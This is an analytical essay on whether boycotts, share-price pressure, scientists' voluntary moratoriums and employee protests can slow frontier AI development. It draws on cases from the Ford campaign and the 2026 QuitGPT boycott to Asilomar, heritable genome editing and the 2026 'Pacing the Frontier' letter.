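The most stubborn company is often a poor target. When the same group wanted an American car maker to act on climate change, it chose Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand, a chairman with a reputation as an environmentalist, and a fuel economy promise it had just broken. Developers that talk most about the dangers of AI may attract protest for the same reason. Anthropic, which presents itself as a responsible developer, faced a hunger strike at its headquarters in 2025.

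A company can also make a small concession in advance to avoid a campaign. In Baron and Diermeier's example, it has to offer less than half of what the activists would otherwise demand, because the activists save the expense of fighting. Baron and Diermeier cite evidence that American firms cut toxic emissions by more than the law required, and that the cuts were larger in states with more environmentalists. But the bargain works only if the activists can promise to leave the company alone afterwards. One group may keep that promise while another starts a new campaign. Such a promise is hard to make in the AI protest movement, which has several independent groups with different demands.

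The time these methods take is another obstacle to using them on AI. The Rainforest Action Network expected each campaign to take three to five years and cost about $1 million a year. That is fast enough to save a forest, but leading AI companies are often only months ahead of one another, and several generations of models could appear before such a campaign ended.

### What protests do to share prices

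King (2011) explains that scholars of social movements mostly attribute the power of boycotts and marches to disruption of a target's resources and routines. The Rainforest Action Network avoids the word "boycott" because it finds lost sales too hard to demonstrate, and tries to damage a company's brand instead. Investors may react to such damage before any customers leave. In January 1991 the shares of Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, returned 26% less than expected after it dismissed its gay and lesbian employees and campaigners called a boycott, although there was no evidence that its sales had dropped.

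Most protests have far less effect. Between 1962 and 1990 the New York Times reported 342 protests against American companies for which daily share prices are available. An event study estimated how investors reacted by comparing the shares' actual returns with those predicted from their past behaviour. On average, the target's shares returned about 1% less than predicted from 20 trading days before a protest to five days after it, and about 0.3% less over the two days ending on the day of the protest.

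Even the 1% may be too high, because some of the companies had other important news at the time, such as lay-offs or a lawsuit. Without those cases, 274 protests remain and the average shortfall over the longer period is 0.4%. The sample also includes only protests that a national newspaper reported, so the figures exclude protests that went unnoticed.

The subject of the protest mattered more than its size. Across 255 of these protests, returns were about 4 percentage points lower when the protest concerned labour and 5.5 points lower when it concerned consumers, other things being equal. Returns were a further 0.1 points lower for each extra paragraph of coverage in the New York Times. The number of protesters made no clear difference, and neither did a boycott, although only about 7% of the protests included one.

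Companies that had received heavy press coverage in the previous year lost less after a protest, presumably because investors learned little new from it. That is a bad sign for campaigners against AI, since the leading developers are constantly in the news. Investors may also distrust campaign groups. Bad news about a company's environmental or social record lowers its share price by about 0.1% on average, but has no detectable effect when it comes from a campaign group.

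These results cover share prices over a few weeks, and the examples from private politics are about concessions. Neither measures how fast a company develops new technology. A falling share price gives a manager a reason to slow development only if doing so would help the price recover, and it might not, because investors may dislike a late product even more than bad publicity.

Baron and Diermeier suggest that the threat of a campaign could slow a whole industry. It lowers the profit that every likely target can expect, so some investors put their money elsewhere and fewer companies enter. This is a prediction from their model, and they did not estimate the size of the effect. AI was still attracting enormous investment in late 2026, after three years of protests.

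### The boycott of ChatGPT

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that the contract was worth up to $200 million.

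A campaign called QuitGPT, organised by self-described democracy activists, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises* mentions another of their grievances, a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a pro-Trump political fund. According to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’*, protesters wanted OpenAI to make a public, legally binding commitment to stay out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

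The campaign's own figures are a poor guide to how many customers left. Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the campaign claimed 1.5 million people had taken action, but that this included people who had only shared boycott messages. The claim soon rose to 2.5 million. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* compared this with more than 900 million users worldwide, so even by the campaign's count, fewer than 0.3% had joined.

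App data are more reliable, and they show a sharp but brief reaction. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, American users uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, and daily use in the United States fell by 13%. By Sunday, daily use was only 2% below the previous week's level, and on Monday the number of daily users worldwide rose by 3%.

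Some of the anger lasted. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reported that uninstalls were more than five times as high as a year earlier in March, and more than twice as high in April. ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, while Anthropic's Claude rose from 1.5% to 13.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The boycott probably explains only part of this shift, because Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten of Apple's App Store after advertising during the Super Bowl. ChatGPT also kept growing worldwide. By June it had a billion monthly app users, reaching that number faster than any other app, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

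Altman renegotiated the contract with the Pentagon within days of OpenAI announcing it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and told employees that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The old wording had mentioned only private information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

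The protesters got only part of what they had asked for. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists no new wording on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could still use the models for all lawful purposes. The ban on surveillance applied to "intentional" and "deliberate" acts, which leaves room for argument about data the military collects by accident. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled explanations had raised more doubts about how far it would go along with the government. The contract survived, and by October the military was reportedly relying more broadly on OpenAI's models (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026).

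The concession condition fits this outcome fairly well. If all 2.5 million supporters had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. If only one in twenty had been paying, the loss would have been $30 million. Either sum could justify adding a few sentences to a contract, and OpenAI gave up little by adding them once the Pentagon had agreed. Cancelling the contract would have been much riskier, because the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing similar work. The timing suggests that criticism caused the change, but it does not show that lost subscriptions did. OpenAI's staff were also watching, and Axios reported that the deal looked uncertain unless the company addressed the worries about surveillance.

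The boycott also shows why consumer pressure may do little to slow frontier AI development. Many protesters recommended Claude, which belongs to another frontier developer, and Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on 27 February and by another 25% the next day. Good substitutes made it easy to leave OpenAI, but the money people spent on them went to its competitors. To reduce the whole industry's revenue, campaigners would have to persuade people to give up AI, which is a much greater sacrifice than switching apps.

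### Listing on a stock market

When a company sells shares to the public, its critics gain a new audience and can buy shares, propose resolutions and point to a public share price. The company also gains shareholders who can sell as soon as a rival pulls ahead. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, reported that QuitGPT was still attracting attention in June 2026, when OpenAI was considering a listing.

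In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year. According to Berkowitz, he said it had too much safety work to do and would do that work better as a private company. If that was the real reason, Altman expected public shareholders to make caution harder. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. In April, Shopifreaks relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had missed its revenue targets and its finance chief feared it might not be able to pay for future computing contracts without faster growth. Staying private does not remove investor pressure either, since a company in that position has to keep raising money.

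Anthropic took the opposite course and listed in November. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called this a very substantial delay in such a close race and said the company would extend it if necessary.

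Anthropic's case shows that a listed developer can delay its research and tell its shareholders about the delay. It is weaker evidence on whether being listed makes a developer less willing to do so, because Anthropic may have decided on the delay before it had public shareholders. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and did not attribute it to customers or investors.

### Whether AI developers care less about profit than biotechnology firms did

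Shame might work less well on AI developers than it did on biotechnology firms if AI developers care less about short-term profit. Their investors have accepted years of heavy spending in the hope of much larger returns later. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 gives the idea some support. It lost its place in a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million because it would not change its terms, and it later accepted a six-week delay in training. But the refusal also brought it a rush of new customers, so it is unclear how much profit Anthropic sacrificed. OpenAI's quick return to the Pentagon and its finance chief's reported worry about paying for computing power are some evidence against the idea.

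In the research on activism, the closest comparison with biotechnology is animal testing. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, a campaign group, won its fights with cosmetics companies but lost those with drug companies. Baron and Diermeier attribute the difference to how easily the public can take part. A shopper can easily pick another lipstick, while a patient can seldom refuse a medicine. Drug companies probably also had more to lose by giving up animal tests. Both explanations hold even if drug makers care about profit as much as cosmetics makers do.

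The same reasoning may explain differences between AI and biotechnology. ChatGPT is a consumer brand with many substitutes, so in this respect OpenAI is more exposed to a boycott than a drug company. This explanation is unproven because there is no direct comparison of how AI and biotechnology companies respond to equal losses.

Even if it were true, it would not make AI companies easier to slow down. A developer that ignores this year's profit to lead the field later has less to fear from a boycott and more to lose from a delay, which threatens the lead it is spending money to win.

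## How scientists persuade other scientists to hold back

Researchers have sometimes restrained one another when no customer or investor was involved. Persuasion and reputational pressure should work better on scientists than on companies, because scientists depend on colleagues for grants, jobs and publication, and those colleagues can judge a technical warning for themselves. Molecular biologists kept to a moratorium for seven months in 1974 and 1975, but restraint failed in nuclear physics in 1939 and in human embryo editing in 2018, in each case because a single laboratory broke it. Restraint over mirror bacteria, the newest case, has held so far, though nobody can make them yet.

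### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to build one. In 1934 he patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and had the British government keep the patent secret. A year later he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilard's British colleagues reacted coolly, according to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They thought the chain reaction was unworkable, and were right about the particular reactions he had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and found secrecy alien to science.

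News of nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each fission released more than one new neutron, and Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about whether it did. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who led the only other group then doing the experiment, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

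The Columbia group had found the same thing. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, again pressed Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

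Joliot refused. He believed in open science and did not expect every laboratory to keep to the agreement. If others published first, he might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. He and his colleagues assumed that copies would reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken news release had convinced them that the Americans had already announced the main result. Weart adds that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr rather than, as far as they knew, from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

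The Columbia physicists then released their own papers, which they had held for about three weeks. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about uranium, and a British physicist warned his government.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but gave way when George Pegram, a respected senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request. Szilard held back a paper of his own on reactor design. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that explained, in effect,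 how to make plutonium.

In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process Turner had described. Colleagues protested from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors and offered to vet papers on fission before publication. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement. France was collapsing at the time, and one leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

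This second restraint lasted. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace recorded the view of Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, that Szilard's campaign had only modest success at first but created a habit of reviewing papers for security. The scientists who started this system had expected it to be temporary, but the army had taken it over by 1943.

### Whether secrecy slowed the German programme

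Weart thought publishing Fermi's carbon figure might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded from his own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. His colleagues then relied on heavy water, a rare substance they never had enough of. On this account, the Germans would have seen their mistake from Fermi's figure. Publication might also have helped friendly scientists, since the British thought carbon was an unlikely choice too.

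Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data and found that the Americans and the Germans had both used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures wrong by about a fifth. Lower absorption is better for a moderator. Bothe's figure for German graphite should have been 7.7 millibarns instead of 9.2, and the recalculated figure for the graphite that Fermi's team eventually used is 4.1. The German graphite really was worse, because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons.

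The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle independently detected the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. A German army review in February 1942 acknowledged his finding but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was also very scarce in Germany. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. If the Germans had read Fermi's figure in 1940, they might have suspected impurities sooner, but they would still have lacked the coke.

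Katja Grace wrote a 2015 case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she judged that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but they may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The graphite research strengthens that second point.

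None of this slowed the leading developer. Szilard wanted to hold back a rival and kept working on reactors himself. The physicists limited what they published, which is closer to delaying a release than to slowing research.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Molecular biologists went further and stopped doing certain experiments. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to stop. In 1971 he planned to join bacterial genes to genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object. Berg privately asked other colleagues what they thought, and that autumn he postponed the part involving *E. coli*.

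New enzymes soon made it easy to join DNA from almost any two organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy turned to Berg, who invited six colleagues to a one-day meeting in April 1974. One of them said that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments.

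In July they published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to other DNA able to copy itself. They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" a third kind, which would put animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines.

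Some scientists resented the letter. A British bacteriologist wished the authors had put it "less pompously", but Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his own experiments and argued for tighter limits. Berg later recalled in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone complied with the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also says that everyone complied, and calls the moratorium the first of its kind in science.

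The moratorium ended on 27 February 1975, after about seven months. Some 150 people, mostly scientists, had spent three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. On the evening before the vote, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and outside regulation, which made them keener to settle the matter themselves. They agreed that most work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk, while some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. He had signed the 1974 letter but had since called for the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions.

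The next day an NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the NIH published full guidelines in 1976. The restrictions stayed largely in place until the end of 1978. They probably delayed researchers more than the moratorium did, because many experiments now required special laboratories, which were scarce. Neither Berg nor Fredrickson estimated how much time the field lost.

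A common explanation is that the moratorium succeeded because it was short, specific and backed by funders. The first two reasons fit well. A biologist who complied gave up only two kinds of experiment and knew that a meeting would review the matter early the next year. Funders mattered more afterwards, since the NIH had no binding rules during the seven months of the moratorium. But most American molecular biologists relied on public grants and could guess that defiance might lose them funding.

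Berg put more weight on who had raised the alarm. The public trusted the warning because it came from the researchers who stood to lose most by stopping, and the scientists settled on rules before lasting opposition had formed. He doubted that the same method would work for disputes involving commercial interests or deep moral disagreement, such as the one over editing human reproductive cells.

Restraint also caused political trouble. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975, describes years of hearings, local battles and proposed laws after the Asilomar meeting. The feared hazards never appeared, so later scientists could see the meeting as either a model of prudence or a warning against alarming the public.

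### Heritable genome editing

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that any resulting child can pass on. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this seem practical in the early 2010s. In March 2015 two groups of scientists published warnings in leading journals. One wanted researchers to stop modifying human reproductive cells altogether. The other, which included Berg, opposed creating babies with edited DNA but wanted laboratory research to continue. An international summit that December took the second position. Its organisers said clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

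In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to resist HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had told him not to proceed, but none had spoken out publicly. The norm against heritable editing could not stop someone willing to work in secret.

The Chinese state imprisoned He Jiankui for three years, and he has since returned to gene-editing research without its support, according to a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely summarised in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, called for countries to halt clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, but did not ask scientists to stop laboratory research.

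In May 2025 three organisations from the gene-therapy field called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says that nobody can yet make such editing safe and that there is no compelling medical need for it. The organisations wanted stronger legal bans. They also wanted institutions to deny funding and academic rewards to researchers who broke the moratorium, and to restrict those researchers' access to equipment and materials. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* noted that the declaration has no legal force.

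The organisations had their own reputation to protect. Their members develop treatments that alter a patient's non-reproductive cells and do not affect future children, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against these treatments as well as heritable editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the other two organisations made this argument in November 2025, in response to new commercial ventures. In their statement, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they appealed to regulators, funders and journal editors to deny such ventures recognition.

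By then American start-ups had begun raising money to edit embryos regardless. A year later their fortunes were mixed, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times investigation:

- **Bootstrap Bio** closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money.
- **Manhattan Genomics** broke up after its founders quarrelled over where to operate.
- **Preventive** raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. It says it will establish whether editing is safe before selling it.
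- **Origin Genomics**, which one of Manhattan's founders started in March 2026, was testing its technology on cells that September, as Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported.

None of these companies had announced an edited baby, and the moratorium call is only part of the reason. Many countries forbid the procedure, and Bootstrap's founder said that few venture capitalists understood the technology. One investor did cite ethical concerns as a reason to stay away, so the stigma has had some effect on funding. Fyodor Urnov, a Berkeley geneticist who signed one of the 2015 warnings, nevertheless thought the companies could not be stopped.

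Laboratory work also continued. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported in June that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. The method corrected some mutations and created others, according to a report cited by ISCT. A moratorium on births delays use of the technology, but it does not prevent such experiments, and each improvement makes the forbidden use easier.

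### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and life on Earth almost always uses the same one. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can make mirror-image proteins and DNA, but nobody has built a living cell from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The group thought building one would take at least a decade. It proposed that researchers stop trying to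 create mirror bacteria and funders refuse to support the work, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror organisms would be safe.

Some of the signatories had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, abandoned her project after discussing the risks with specialists in other fields. Like Berg in 1971, she knew the work well and was the first to stop. Her decision is unusually clear evidence of persuasion, because she had reason to continue and changed course before any public campaign began.

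Scientists discussed the warning in February 2025 at a meeting that marked fifty years since Asilomar, and held conferences on it in Paris that June and in Manchester that September. More meetings followed in 2026. Few participants defended making a mirror bacterium, and they turned to debating the steps towards one. The hardest case is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins in a cell. A mirror-image ribosome could produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell.

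Some researchers consider a ban premature because mirror life is still far off and its dangers are untested. Sceptics have asked whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food in a world of ordinary molecules. Those who signed the warning reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that nobody can test the worst case safely. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, has objected that broad restrictions could block useful chemistry that poses no such danger. The narrow version of the ban avoids most of this objection, but it would let researchers get much closer to making a living mirror cell.

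Nobody can yet measure any effect of the warning on the pace of development. If mirror bacteria were at least ten years away in 2024, their absence in 2026 would be expected with or without the warning.

### When restraint among scientists holds

Restraint could be easier when few people can do the work, the line between acceptable and unacceptable work is clear, peers control funding and publication, and early profit is unlikely. The cases differ in these conditions.

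| Case | Able to do the work | Where the line lay | Peers' control | Near-term profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two groups on the key experiment | Publishing neutron results | Weak | Hopes of nuclear power | Failed in about three weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | A few American laboratories | Papers that Breit's committee judged sensitive | Strong over American journals | Little | Lasted, then passed to the state |
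| Recombinant DNA | A growing but close-knit field | Two kinds of experiment | Strong | Little | Held for seven months, then gave way to rules |
| Heritable editing | Many laboratories | Starting a pregnancy | Weak over private money | Uncertain, but enough to attract investors | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | A living mirror cell; earlier steps disputed | Strong over public grants | None from the organism | Unbroken so far |

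An agreement to hold back is more likely to last among a few laboratories, because a single refusal can be enough to end it. If each laboratory has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is about 60% for ten laboratories and about 8% for fifty. Even a small group can fail, as in 1939, when only two teams were doing the crucial fission experiment and the plan to withhold results still collapsed. Their decisions were not independent either, since Joliot's refusal led Columbia to publish.

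Heritable editing is the best test of whether a clear line deters researchers. Everyone could tell that He Jiankui had crossed it, which made him easy to condemn, but the clarity did not deter him. Lines also affect what researchers do instead. Recombinant DNA researchers could turn to other experiments during their seven-month pause, while embryo researchers can keep improving the forbidden technique.

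The two attempts at nuclear secrecy give the clearest evidence of the effect of control over publication, because they involved many of the same people. Szilard relied on each laboratory's goodwill in 1939, whereas Breit later had the editors' agreement and could act on every paper that reached an American journal. The war had also become much more frightening by then, so control over publication doesn't fully explain his committee's success. Universities can control experiments in a similar way, as Harvard's advisory committee did when it halted a solar geoengineering project. Private money weakens that control. For example, Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening, is paying for research on heritable editing at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing to its customers. Leading AI companies depend even less on their peers, because they pay for their own research and can improve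 their models without publishing.

The effect of profit is harder to separate from the effects of the other conditions. The biologists of 1974 had few commercial interests, and Genentech, which led the biotechnology industry, was founded only in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. A similar request a few years later would have had to persuade investors as well as scientists. Calls to hold back embryo editing already face that problem, although Bootstrap's failure suggests that the expected profits are still too distant for most investors.

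## Pressure from employees and recruits

Leading AI companies can do without research grants and academic journals, but they need the few people who know how to build the most advanced models. Employees have used this dependence to win concessions. Google decided in 2018 not to renew a military contract after its employees protested, and OpenAI stopped threatening to take away departing employees' shares in 2024. Neither concession slowed the company's research. A researcher's resignation in September 2026 reached far more people than any earlier protest by AI staff, but its effect on the pace of development is hard to separate from the effect of the accidents that preceded it.

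### Why staff can cost a company more than customers

A researcher who resigns can disrupt a company more than a customer who cancels a subscription, because the researcher's skills may take months to replace. The company has to find and train a successor, and it loses what the researcher knew about unfinished work. Employees can also object without leaving. Refusing a task is usually less disruptive than resigning, because a manager can give the work to a willing colleague unless the whole team refuses. Public criticism by an insider can put off customers, officials and future recruits, who may trust an employee more than a campaigner. When a recruit chooses a rival, the company misses out on that person's work and its competitor gains it.

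A few specialists may have more power over a company's pace than thousands of other employees who sign a petition. Suppose five members of a fifty-person training team resign and each takes six months to replace. The team loses 30 of its 600 person-months of work that year, or 5%, which puts it about two and a half weeks behind. If those five were the only people who understood a crucial part of the system, the delay could be closer to six months.

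Employees' power to pressure AI companies may be shrinking, because a company loses less when a researcher leaves if AI can do more of the research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing most of the code added to the company's codebase.

Employees do not always want caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and had not asked for slower development. Still, the employees helped reverse a decision by the only people with the authority to restrain their chief executive. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of shares.

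### Google and Project Maven

The best-known success for employees concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to withdraw from the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly one in twenty of the staff, and about a dozen employees resigned.

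On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. A week later Google published a set of principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The company said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

Google gave up little money in the short run. The contract was worth at least $15 million at first, according to internal emails obtained by The Intercept, while Google's parent company had about $110 billion in revenue the year before. But managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, so giving it up could have become expensive.

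The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main software supplier, and in 2024 the US Army awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

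The protest therefore kept only Google out of one kind of work, for less than seven years. It may have delayed Maven while the Pentagon found replacements, but nobody has measured by how much. The employees objected to a use of AI, so Google could meet their demand and still improve its models as fast as before.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Insiders can only warn the public if they can afford to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though, by his account, the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

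Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI dropped the clause and began releasing former employees from their promises. The company needed to keep hiring people who would be paid largely in shares, so the threat to take shares back probably harmed the company more than the criticism it prevented would have.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop suppressing criticism about risks, encourage open debate, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. None of this required a company to slow down, but the letter helped campaigners for a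 slower pace indirectly by making later warnings less risky for the people giving them.

### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Recruits may also spread caution without protesting. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's hires had joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few have done so, he wrote, other companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail".

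The mechanism is plausible, because a company that keeps losing good candidates for the same reason has a motive to fix the problem. But Amodei is an interested party. The story makes Anthropic look good and supports his argument for building frontier AI at all, which is that a careful leading company can get others to behave better. He did not name any rival that had responded in this way or any practice it had copied.

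The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates need to fit Anthropic's culture, so they may praise a safety practice to get the job. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Amodei makes his request only after a candidate has accepted, which weakens this motive, though a new employee may still want to please the boss. A false impression could even make rivals more careful, until they found that copying the practice did not improve their hiring.

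There is little independent evidence. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks job changes, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. This fits Amodei's account, but pay, working conditions or the prospect of rising share prices could also explain it. A field experiment in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019) comes closer to isolating the effect of an employer's reputation. It found that advertising a job as socially oriented raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. Those were data-entry jobs, so the result may not apply to AI researchers, who choose between far better offers.

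Even if the mechanism works as Amodei describes, it might not slow AI down. A rival that wants to stop losing candidates will copy whatever practice those candidates mention, and a company gives up much less by publishing a risk report than by delaying a model. The more careful company is also a frontier developer, and recruits who choose it make it stronger. Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field.

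### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the biggest collective statement by AI staff, was published on 28 July 2026. It warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. Its signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause.

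The letter had 1,134 signatures at publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by early September. Most of those who had signed by then did so before the letter was public, so publicity added fairly few signatures.

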